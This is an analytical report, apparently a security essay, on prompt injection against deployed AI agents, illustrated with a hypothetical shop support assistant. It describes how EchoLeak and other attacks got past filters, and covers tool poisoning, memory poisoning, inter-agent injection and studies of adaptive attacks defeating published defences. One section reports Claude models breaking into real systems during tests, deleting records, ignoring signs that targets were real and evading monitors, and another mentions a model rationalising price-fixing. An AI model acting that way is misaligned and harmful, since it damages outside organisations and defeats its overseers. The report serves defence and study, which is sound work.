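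**The model will obey a warning in the prompt.** Riley Goodside's experiments cast doubt on this in 2022, when GPT-3 followed an injected order despite a long warning. Willison says a warning that works in trials may fail later because a model can respond differently to the same input and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endlessly many ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that prompt wording and special training offer some protection but no guarantee.

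The assumption persists even in advice on how to prevent another EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral recommend "a hard separation" between trusted and untrusted content. One of their suggested methods is to put tags around outside text and instruct the model not to follow commands inside them, which works only if the model obeys. Their table of defences lists tagging as effective against several parts of the attack, but these ratings are predictions because they ran no experiments.

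**A filter that passed its test will stop real attacks.** The EchoLeak attack got past all three of Copilot's relevant safeguards. A classifier, a model trained to detect injected instructions, missed the attacker's email because it read like a message to a person. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing one. A browser policy allowed images to load only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could forward requests to the attacker.

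A check outside the model works only if it covers every route it is meant to close. EchoLeak got past the link filter and the browser policy, though both were ordinary software outside the model. In ReLeak, a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox also failed, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. Filters are still useful, because an attacker must then deceive the filter as well as the agent's model, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. But a good test score does not guarantee security. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks and calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where attackers can keep trying until they find something in the other 5%.

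Designers of older agents assumed that **someone would notice a bad action**. This assumption fails if the person in charge cannot see the action. The EchoLeak email instructed Copilot not to mention the email, and the leak would have looked like a broken image at most. An employee could have checked the answer carefully, found no mistakes, and still lost the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may also approve unsafe actions they can see.

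Many agents also run unattended. Of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 15 can run in the background, and some handle requests in hourly or overnight batches. A reviewer who reads the results the next morning may still be able to correct a wrong answer in time, but cannot recall data that has already left the system.

### Two tests of exposure

Willison's "lethal trifecta", published in June 2025, is a quick way to find agents from which an attacker could steal data. An agent is in danger if it combines three capabilities:

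- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The last of these is easy to overlook because any tool that can make a web request provides it, as does one that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, which could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish proposed changes.

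The support assistant has all three capabilities, because it can read order records, read customers' tickets and send email. Restricting the mail tool to the customer who opened the ticket removes less risk than it seems to, since that customer may be the attacker. An injected ticket could make the assistant look up someone else's order and include it in an apparently normal reply. To prevent this, the shop would also have to restrict the order tool to that customer's orders, so that an attacker could obtain only their own records.

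The trifecta covers theft and omits other kinds of harm. If the shop let its assistant cancel orders, an injected ticket could cause losses without any data leaving. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, takes this into account. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

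- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as an order. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

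The shop could remove any one of the three properties, with very different results:

| Properties kept | Change to the support assistant | Main cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only text written by staff | It can no longer deal with tickets |
| A and C | It loses access to orders and other private records | It can answer only general questions, and an attacker might use it to send deceptive email from the shop's address |
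| A and B | It drafts replies, and an employee approves each one before it goes out | The employee may approve a bad draft |

For a support assistant, keeping A and B is the most practical choice, although the shop would also have to block less obvious ways for data to leave. If the program that displays a draft loads images automatically, data could leave before the employee has approved anything. Meta's example of a travel assistant includes a suitable control, which lets the assistant open web addresses from trusted sources but not addresses it has composed itself, since those could contain private data.

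The option that keeps A and C depends on what the shop regards as sensitive. Meta says an injection has no meaningful impact on an email agent that can't reach sensitive data or systems. The support assistant could still write to customers in the shop's name, so the shop should probably count the mail account as a sensitive system. In that case, the assistant would still have all three properties.

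Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The support assistant could check a courier's website before it has access to any private data, then permanently lose its web and mail tools before it opens the order record. This is meant to break the path from an untrusted input through private data to an outside action.

Both tests require only a list of the agent's tools and data sources, so a company can apply them without attacking the agent. An agent that passes may still be unsafe. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule does not cover less serious harms such as false information in an answer. For example, a ticket containing injected instructions could still make the assistant falsely tell an employee that a customer is owed a refund.

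### Agents with limited powers

One objection to the argument is that many deployed agents can do little damage, since they may only read data, stop after a few steps or serve a company's own employees. Pan and colleagues found that all these limits were common, and the teams they interviewed said such designs provided security implicitly.

EchoLeak challenges this view because Copilot had similar limits. It served only employees with accounts, it could not send email on its own, and the attack needed only one answer. Data could still get out because Copilot could read private material and the software that displayed its answer could contact other computers. An agent that only reads data may therefore have every capability in the lethal trifecta, even without a tool for sending data.

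The limits do reduce the possible harm. EchoLeak, for example, received a lower severity score because it was rated as having no effect on the integrity or availability of data. If the support assistant could not send email, an attacker could not use it to deceive other customers.

Some restrictions go further and make one of the premises false. According to Pan and colleagues, some customer-facing agents retrieve information only from document stores chosen in advance. If only staff can write to those stores, an outsider cannot plant instructions in the documents, although a customer can still type them into the chat. An agent that serves only employees and reads only text written by employees would not be exposed to outsiders, but it could still be at risk from a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

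The objection therefore holds for agents that read nothing written by outsiders and for agents with nothing worth stealing or changing. For other agents, it is relevant to how much an attacker could gain. The survey by Pan and colleagues cannot show how many agents are in each group.

### Putting a newer model in an old design

The age of a design might also matter less if a company could replace the model inside it. Suppliers train newer models to resist injection, and most companies do not build their own. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use closed models from a supplier, and 14 use models with no extra training. In principle, such a team could change the model and keep the same tools, permissions and workflow.

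The interviews showed that an upgrade can break an agent's workflow, so some teams keep an old model running. The evidence is thin, since Pan and colleagues identify only one such team and do not say how common the practice is. However, several other teams avoided giving models extra training partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed, which suggests that the problem is real.

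A successful upgrade would also fix only part of the problem. The model might be more likely to obey a warning, but the same outsiders could still write to the agent, and its tools could still reach the same data. In October 2025 Meta described prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all LLMs, and ReLeak shows that such attacks still worked on a major product in 2026. The 2024 AgentDojo tests suggested that greater capability can even help an attacker.

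Newer models may resist many attacks that worked when older agents were built, so an upgrade can still be worth the trouble. A company that upgrades should repeat its tests of both ordinary work and resistance to attack. If the support assistant can still access every order and email anyone, a single malicious ticket that gets past the new model can do as much damage as before.

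## Threats through tools, memory, other agents and the agent's own conduct

Some newer threats differ from the attack described by the lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two, in which an outsider writes text, the agent reads it while working, and the harm follows before the session ends. Instructions can also reach an agent through a tool description, its own saved notes or a message from another agent. A second program in the user's browser can start an agent without giving it any text. In 2026, several models also broke into real organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had attacked the models.

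Research on three of these threats appeared within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers it alongside research on tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), under a headline attributing all four problems to the same flaw. The differences matter more to a company that has to repair its agents. A vendor can make a small code change to stop its software accepting forged clicks, but a false note in an agent's memory may remain after the vendor has updated every program involved.

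### Instructions in a tool's description

A model learns what each tool does from a short description that the harness puts in the prompt. The online shop's developers write the descriptions of their own ticket, order and mail tools. But if they connect an outside tool through MCP, whoever runs the tool's server supplies the description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described an attack that places instructions for the model in this text. The company called the attack "tool poisoning" and warned that it could expose sensitive data or cause unauthorised actions. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those affected.

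This attack means the company can't assume that everything in the prompt before a task begins comes from someone it trusts. A poisoned tool description may have more influence than a poisoned ticket. In the prompt format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, tool descriptions are placed with the developer's instructions, which take priority over tool results. The description is also in the prompt even if the agent never calls the tool.

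Suppose the shop connects a courier's server so that its support assistant can track parcels. The tracking tool's description could include an instruction about how to use the unrelated mail tool. Willison calls this tool shadowing, in which a malicious server interferes with calls to a trusted one because the same agent is connected to both.

A server can also supply a harmless tool description for a developer to approve, then change it later. In Willison's example, a tool that looks safe on the first day is sending the user's access keys to an attacker by the seventh. A review at the time of connection therefore covers only the description supplied that day.

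Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it would work against agents in general. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) included poisoned descriptions in a test of a multi-agent system, and 42% of 50 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from the most susceptible of three models, all released in 2024, so it is weak evidence of the rate for a current model. It is still enough reason to list the operator of every connected server in a threat model as someone who can write into the prompt. The shop would have to add the courier and anyone who might take over the courier's server.

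### A forged click in the browser

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets its model, Claude, act in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed a flaw that let another extension start some of Claude's tasks. The extension waited for a click on claude.ai but did not check whether a person or a program had made it (The Hacker News, 2026). Any other extension that could run a script on that site could forge the click and choose from nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

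The extension's developers had assumed that a click shows what the user wants. The attacker does not need to write anything for the model to read, because Anthropic wrote the prompt for each task. The flaw is better described as an ordinary software fault, since even a model that resisted every injection would have started the task. Manifold classed it as indirect prompt injection in OWASP's scheme because the forged click triggers a prompt. Manifold reproduced the flaw with three different Claude models.

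Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still had to approve the task before Claude could read anything, and 9.6 for users who had turned on "Act without asking". The other extension needed access to claude.ai, and the task ran silently only if the user had turned approval off, so Constantin's claim that any extension a user installs could "quietly hijack" Claude overstates the danger.

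Anthropic had already dealt with part of the problem. After a related flaw called ClaudeBleed became public in April, it restricted other programs to the nine tasks instead of letting them give Claude any prompt. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, but Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the fault still there. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July.

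Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, criticises companies that assess a browser agent as they would any extension, by checking its permissions, vendor and known flaws. Borah argues that vendors can fix bugs, but no patch affects the authority the agent has while it works. Claude would still have access to the user's accounts after a patch, so a threat model for such an agent has to include the other software in the same browser and every event that can start a task.

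### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and past work, and the harness adds them to later prompts. Configuration files work similarly but hold standing instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps both in plain text files that it can edit, including the file that lists its scheduled tasks.

If an agent saves notes, restarting it does not always remove what an attacker put in the prompt. The Agents Rule of Two relies on a restart removing it, because the rule counts an agent's properties within one session. For example, an attacker's ticket might lead the shop's assistant to save a note that gives the attacker's email address as the courier's. A week later, in a session with no tickets, an employee asks the assistant to email the courier a list of deliveries, and the assistant sends customers' names and addresses to the attacker.

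Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that stored notes could bring an attack back after a reset. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested a harder version, in which the attacker sends a single email and gets no response from the agent. They counted an attack as successful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The agent saved the false fact or preference that the attacker had chosen.
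- Its visible reply did not reveal this to the user.
- The false memory changed what the agent did in a later session.

The researchers wrote 108 cases and used 52 of them to train a small language model to compose the emails. The model was trained against an imitation of a personal agent, not the agents it would later attack. They then tested it on the other 56 cases. When the agent checked its mailbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 49 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 40 (71.4%) against an agent the researchers had built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and the Sonnet 4.6 model. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2% when a user had asked the agent to go through the mail.

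Cruder emails that simply told the agent to save something and not mention it never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its agent only with such emails would have concluded that the agent's memory was safe.

One countermeasure was to ask the agent to state what it had checked and done. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, this cut the attack's full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's reply now revealed the attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%. Someone would therefore have to read the reply, notice the problem and delete the memory, which is unlikely to happen promptly if the agent checks its mail overnight.

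Zhang and colleagues started their tests with the email already in the inbox. In practice, a spam filter might have stopped some of the attacks. They also assumed that users do not look at their agent's memory, and they did not test whether a false note survives weeks of normal use. A language model judged the outcomes. When the false memory concerned cybersecurity, the models usually saved it but were less likely to act on it later.

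Microsoft (2026) reported in February a growing number of real-world attempts by businesses to poison AI assistants' memory for promotional purposes. It warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites could affect what an assistant recommends. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* puts Microsoft's count at more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 60 days. The count covers attempts, and companies seeking recommendations are a much milder threat than attackers intent on theft.

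The harm could be greater in an agent that writes software. Cisco warns that a compromised memory could make a coding agent weaken security throughout a company's code and spread bad practices to colleagues who use the same tools. Configuration files can also have a lasting effect. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), attackers who misuse commercial models now favour planting a configuration file that the agent loads and trusts in every session.

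A threat model should therefore treat memory both as something to protect and as a route for attack. Deleting a malicious ticket and restarting the assistant does not remove what the assistant saved after reading the ticket, so someone at the shop also has to find out what it saved.

### Messages between agents

Some companies divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator agent assigns the work and combines the results. In such a system, an agent that never reads outside text directly can still receive it through another agent. The shop might have one agent summarise tickets and another issue refunds. A customer's words could then reach the refund agent through the summary, even though that agent reads only internal messages. Designers may miss this risk if they assume that messages from other agents in the same system are safe to act on.

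Paul and Nandy tested this risk in a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator coordinated agents that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and produced the output. They identified 14 routes of attack and tried each one 50 times. An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. At first, the agents' only protection was warnings in their prompts.

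| Route of attack | Prompt warnings only | With signed messages | With boundary checks | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 routes) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions (4 routes) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4 routes) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator (3 routes) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 3.4% |

A signed message lists the agents that contributed to it and carries a cryptographic signature that proves which agent sent it. The receiving agent sets aside any message without a valid signature. Boundary checks examine everything that enters or leaves an agent. They enforce a format and a maximum length, and use a classifier to look for instructions. The other two defences are restricting each agent's tools and watching for unusual patterns of communication.

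The fall from 31% to 2.8% is impressive but hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents attacks in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its output, but a signature shows only who sent a message, not where its content came from. If a malicious ticket takes control of the shop's summarising agent, that agent will still sign its misleading summary, and the refund agent will accept the signature. Signing should work much better against forged messages than against this kind of attack. The record of contributors might help, but only if the receiving agent trusts some contributors less than others, and the paper describes no such rule.

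Other figures in the study are also puzzling. Boundary checks apply to every message between agents, yet they left the success rate for that route at exactly 31%. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, so the result can't be a simple count of successes. The researchers may have averaged several runs. They also give an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but weighting the rates in the last column by the number of routes gives

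(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The choice of models and attacks limits the results further. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates for each route, which makes the baseline look worse than it would for a typical system. They refined their attacks to get past the warnings in the prompts but did not adapt them to the four defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did so might succeed more often. They report a 2.3% false alarm rate for the classifier but not how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed.

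The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an injection can pass from one agent to another, but weak evidence of how much the defences would help. A threat model should treat a message from another agent as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text that agent has read. By that standard, the shop's refund agent is exposed to every customer who can open a ticket.

### Harm without an attacker

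In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing several of its models had entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and later found a fourth.

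Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September. In each test, which involved no injected instructions, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

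Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated the cases mainly as operational failures. The September assessment was more critical of the models. It found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real (biased reasoning) and were willing to cause harm to complete a task (recklessness). When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

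Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, considers the OpenAI case chiefly a failure of containment and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But poor isolation cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

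A company with an ordinary support agent has reasons not to overreact. The models were carrying out simulated cyberattacks without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. By contrast, most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed need a user's input within ten steps. Anthropic considers the models' behaviour unlikely when nobody has told a model to attack anything, and it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent research organisation.

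In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models' reasoning described the setting as simulated. The company has also seen milder problems outside hacking exercises. In a test of business decisions, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical.

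Monitoring also had gaps. Anthropic found that the safeguards in one mode of its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

These incidents show that an agent can cause serious harm without an attacker. An agent that reads only text written by staff can pass the Agents Rule of Two even if it can access private data and change records, but it could still misuse both abilities in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If the shop tells its assistant to clear the ticket queue and lets it issue refunds, the assistant might refund customers who are not entitled to anything, just to close their tickets. To account for this, a threat model has to cover what the agent could do with its permissions even when nothing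 it reads is malicious.

### Demonstrations, detections and losses

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through tool descriptions, the forged click and messages between agents, but only in conditions they chose. Memory poisoning has been both demonstrated and detected. A detection is evidence that someone tried an attack, while a confirmed loss requires that the attempt succeeded and did harm. The confirmed intrusions into outside systems happened during the AI companies' own tests and involved no criminals.

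Check Point Research's detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed in May. Check Point takes this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because long attacks are more typical of documents and web pages than of a chat box. However, length is only indirect evidence of where a prompt came from, and two months is a short period. The figures also do not measure how many attacks succeeded. Much of the report concerns criminals who use AI to break into ordinary systems, which is a different problem from attacks on a company's own agents.

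Google searched for injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people check them. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. Most of the instructions it found were harmless, such as pranks that tried to change an assistant's tone or attempts to promote a business. The few aimed at stealing data were crude and looked like experiments.

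Most of the search's initial matches were false alarms from research papers, articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Detection figures from a company that does not check its results by hand could include many of these. Google's method could also undercount attacks, because it could miss those with unusual wording and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email.

Criminals have begun to sell tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some calendar programs add invitations automatically, so an assistant might read one before the user accepts it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that one of the advertised PDF methods would work. It also cites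 a real scam page, found by the research group Unit 42, with hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement.

Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these techniques widely. The lack of confirmed losses is only mildly reassuring, since some may go unnoticed. A successful memory attack leaves the user with a normal-looking reply, and many companies cannot tell an agent's actions from an employee's. Proofpoint also suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. If that is right, the small number of known cases reflects the criminals' priorities and is not evidence that the agents are well protected.

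## Defences that rely on the model to recognise an attack

The quickest way to protect a deployed agent is to add something around its model, such as a stricter prompt or a filter for incoming text. These defences are model-reliant, meaning they work only if the agent's own model, or a second one that checks what the agent reads, recognises or resists malicious text. Older agents tend to have them because a company can add them without changing the agent's tools, permissions or workflow. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, relied partly on a classifier, which missed the EchoLeak email.

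### Warnings and markers in the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions in outside text. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text and tells the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads it again just before acting. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses software to search for the prompt wording that stops the most attacks in a known collection.

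At the online shop, the harness could put markers around each ticket, add a line saying that the text between them is only information, and repeat the employee's request at the end. A developer could do this quickly, and it would lengthen each prompt only slightly. David C, who doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection, accepts that marking outside text can make an attack harder.

However, the effect may sometimes be small, because the style of a ticket could influence the model more than these markers do, as Ye and colleagues found with role markers.

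### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model that inspects text before the agent's model reads it, or the agent's output before it takes effect. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each text, and the harness blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Other filters remove only the suspicious passage.

Choosing a threshold is hard because legitimate tickets far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, five of them malicious, and its detector catches 80% of the malicious tickets but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag about 104 tickets, of which only four would be attacks. A higher threshold would inconvenience fewer honest customers but let more attacks through.

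Two research designs look for the effect of an attack instead of suspicious wording. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and instructs it to repeat the word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably redirected the model. MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to the outside text, because the user's request was absent. In the shop, a request to summarise a ticket should not cause the assistant to send an email. Both designs depend partly on the attacker not knowing about the hidden check, and MELON needs a second run of the model for each task.

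### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions. They generate prompts in which outside text contains an instruction, then train the model to continue with the user's task. Research examples include StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Circuit Breakers applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. OpenAI uses a more general version, which ranks roles from the system message down to tool results and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict.

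A company that buys its model gets this training from the supplier, but has to change models to benefit from later improvements. The training examples include only attacks that a person or program has already produced. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experience with image-recognition systems, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Those systems became meaningfully resistant only when developers searched for new attacks throughout the training, and then only to the kinds of attack they had searched for.

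### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence under test. For example, the standard attack in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, has not changed since its developers wrote it. A static test is cheap and easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking whether an update has made an agent worse.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or probes the defence and adjusts to it. Real attackers can do this too, and security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. A defence that works only while its design is secret could fail once someone publishes it.

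A good score against a fixed set of attacks can mislead in two ways. The defence may have learned superficial features of those attacks, which a new attack need not share. Or the model may already resist them without the defence. *AutoDojo* reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would have appeared to work.

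Image-recognition researchers met the same problem years earlier. Many defences that withstood fixed attacks failed once researchers adapted the attacks, and in a 2020 study researchers broke 13 defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive tests. Passing an adaptive test is therefore also limited evidence that a defence works, because a more skilled tester might have broken it. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that a test can, at most, fail to show that a defence is broken.

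### Twelve defences against determined attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. They used automated methods and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

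The results for each kind of defence were similar:

- **Prompt wording:** Attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching succeeded in more than 95% of cases. RPO failed in 98%.
- **Training:** StruQ failed in every case tested, MetaSecAlign in 96% and Circuit Breakers in 100%.
- **Detectors:** Attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time. PIGuard did better, at 71%.
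- **Hidden checks:** Attackers bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. They succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

Keeping MELON's hidden check secret helped only modestly, since an attacker who knew nothing about it still succeeded about three times in four. The attacks also continued to work when the researchers put several detectors in front of the same model.

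The contest participants found successful attacks in every scenario they tried, including 265 against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. These counts prove that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how often an attempt works. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of them solved it.

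An attack success rate "above 90%" is not the chance that the next malicious ticket will succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and they did not measure how much effort an attack required. Their attacks on detectors also used the detector's own confidence score, which a customer submitting a ticket would not see. They tested defences differently, following the original papers, and warn against comparing the results, so PIGuard's 71% is weak evidence that it is better than the other products.

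Detectors may still stop most of the attacks that a company faces today. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence because they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attempts. Most of the malicious instructions that Google found on public web pages were unsophisticated. But relying on a detector leaves a company vulnerable to skilled attackers.

### A cheaper attacker

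*AutoDojo* tests a more ordinary attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent has and sees only whether an attack succeeds. For each goal, the attacker has six rounds to revise the attack using a commercial language model. A patient customer who can submit many tickets could do something similar. The benchmark covers ten defences and five main target models.

The table compares static and adaptive results from the two studies. Each figure is the share of AgentDojo cases in which the attacker achieved the goal. The attackers and models differed, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences.

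| Defence | Study | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a trained model | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a detector | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspicious text | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |

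PIGuard's measured success rate depends heavily on the attacker and the model. It stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero. But *AutoDojo*'s attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases against the first model and 4.6% against the second, and the stronger attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues reached 71%.

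GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the best current models. They are more relevant to agents that still run models of that age.

PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also reduced utility by between a quarter and a half on every model in the benchmark, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed, as well as injected instructions. If the shop's filter deleted the order number from a ticket, for example, the assistant could not look up the order.

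### Tasks that leave the choice of action to outside text

An average success rate also conceals large differences between tasks. *AutoDojo*'s researchers sorted the user requests in AgentDojo by how much the user had decided in advance:

- In a **fully specified** task, the user states the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request.
- In a **parameter-open** task, the user states the action but leaves some details to outside content. Paying the bill in a particular file is an example, since the amount and the payee are in the file.
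- In an **action-open** task, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, as when someone asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. In the static test, PIGuard and the other strong filters seemed to make every group much safer. But when the attacks were adapted, PIGuard let through 17.3% of them on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on action-open tasks.

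Filters have particular trouble with action-open tasks because they look for text that resembles an instruction to the model. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document calls for, a malicious request can resemble any other item in the document. System-level designs that limit the possible actions do not have to recognise the request, and three such designs kept every group at or below 11%.

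"Deal with the newest ticket" is an action-open task. The employee lets the customer's text determine what the agent does, so the shop should expect a rate closer to PIGuard's 54.2% than to its average of 28.0%, at least with a similar model. A narrower request, such as telling the customer in a certain ticket when their order will arrive, leaves only details to outside text. It would probably be safer but save the employee less work. Agents are useful largely because people can delegate such choices to them, so this weakness is hard to avoid by changing how people write their requests.

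### Why injection may never have a complete fix

The experiments show that particular defences failed, and someone might still invent one that works. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's article of December 2025, David C gives a more general reason for doubt. The argument has four steps:

1. A current language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.
2. A database engine does have one, which is why engineers could fix SQL injection at its root.
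3. Detectors, markers and special training all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
4. An added distinction of this kind can make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.

David C concludes that there is "a good chance" engineers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, but does not claim to have proved this. If they can't, companies will always have some residual risk, even with all their chosen protections in place.

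The first two steps are hard to dispute. SQL injection became rare only after years of breaches, which peaked around 2010, even though a complete fix was available. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

The step from "added" to "unreliable" is the weakest. David C observes that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past filters that block known phrases. This point has less force against a model that has learned to respond to meaning. An endless supply of possible inputs does not by itself make a defence unreliable, just as a sound method of addition gets every sum right even though there are infinitely many.

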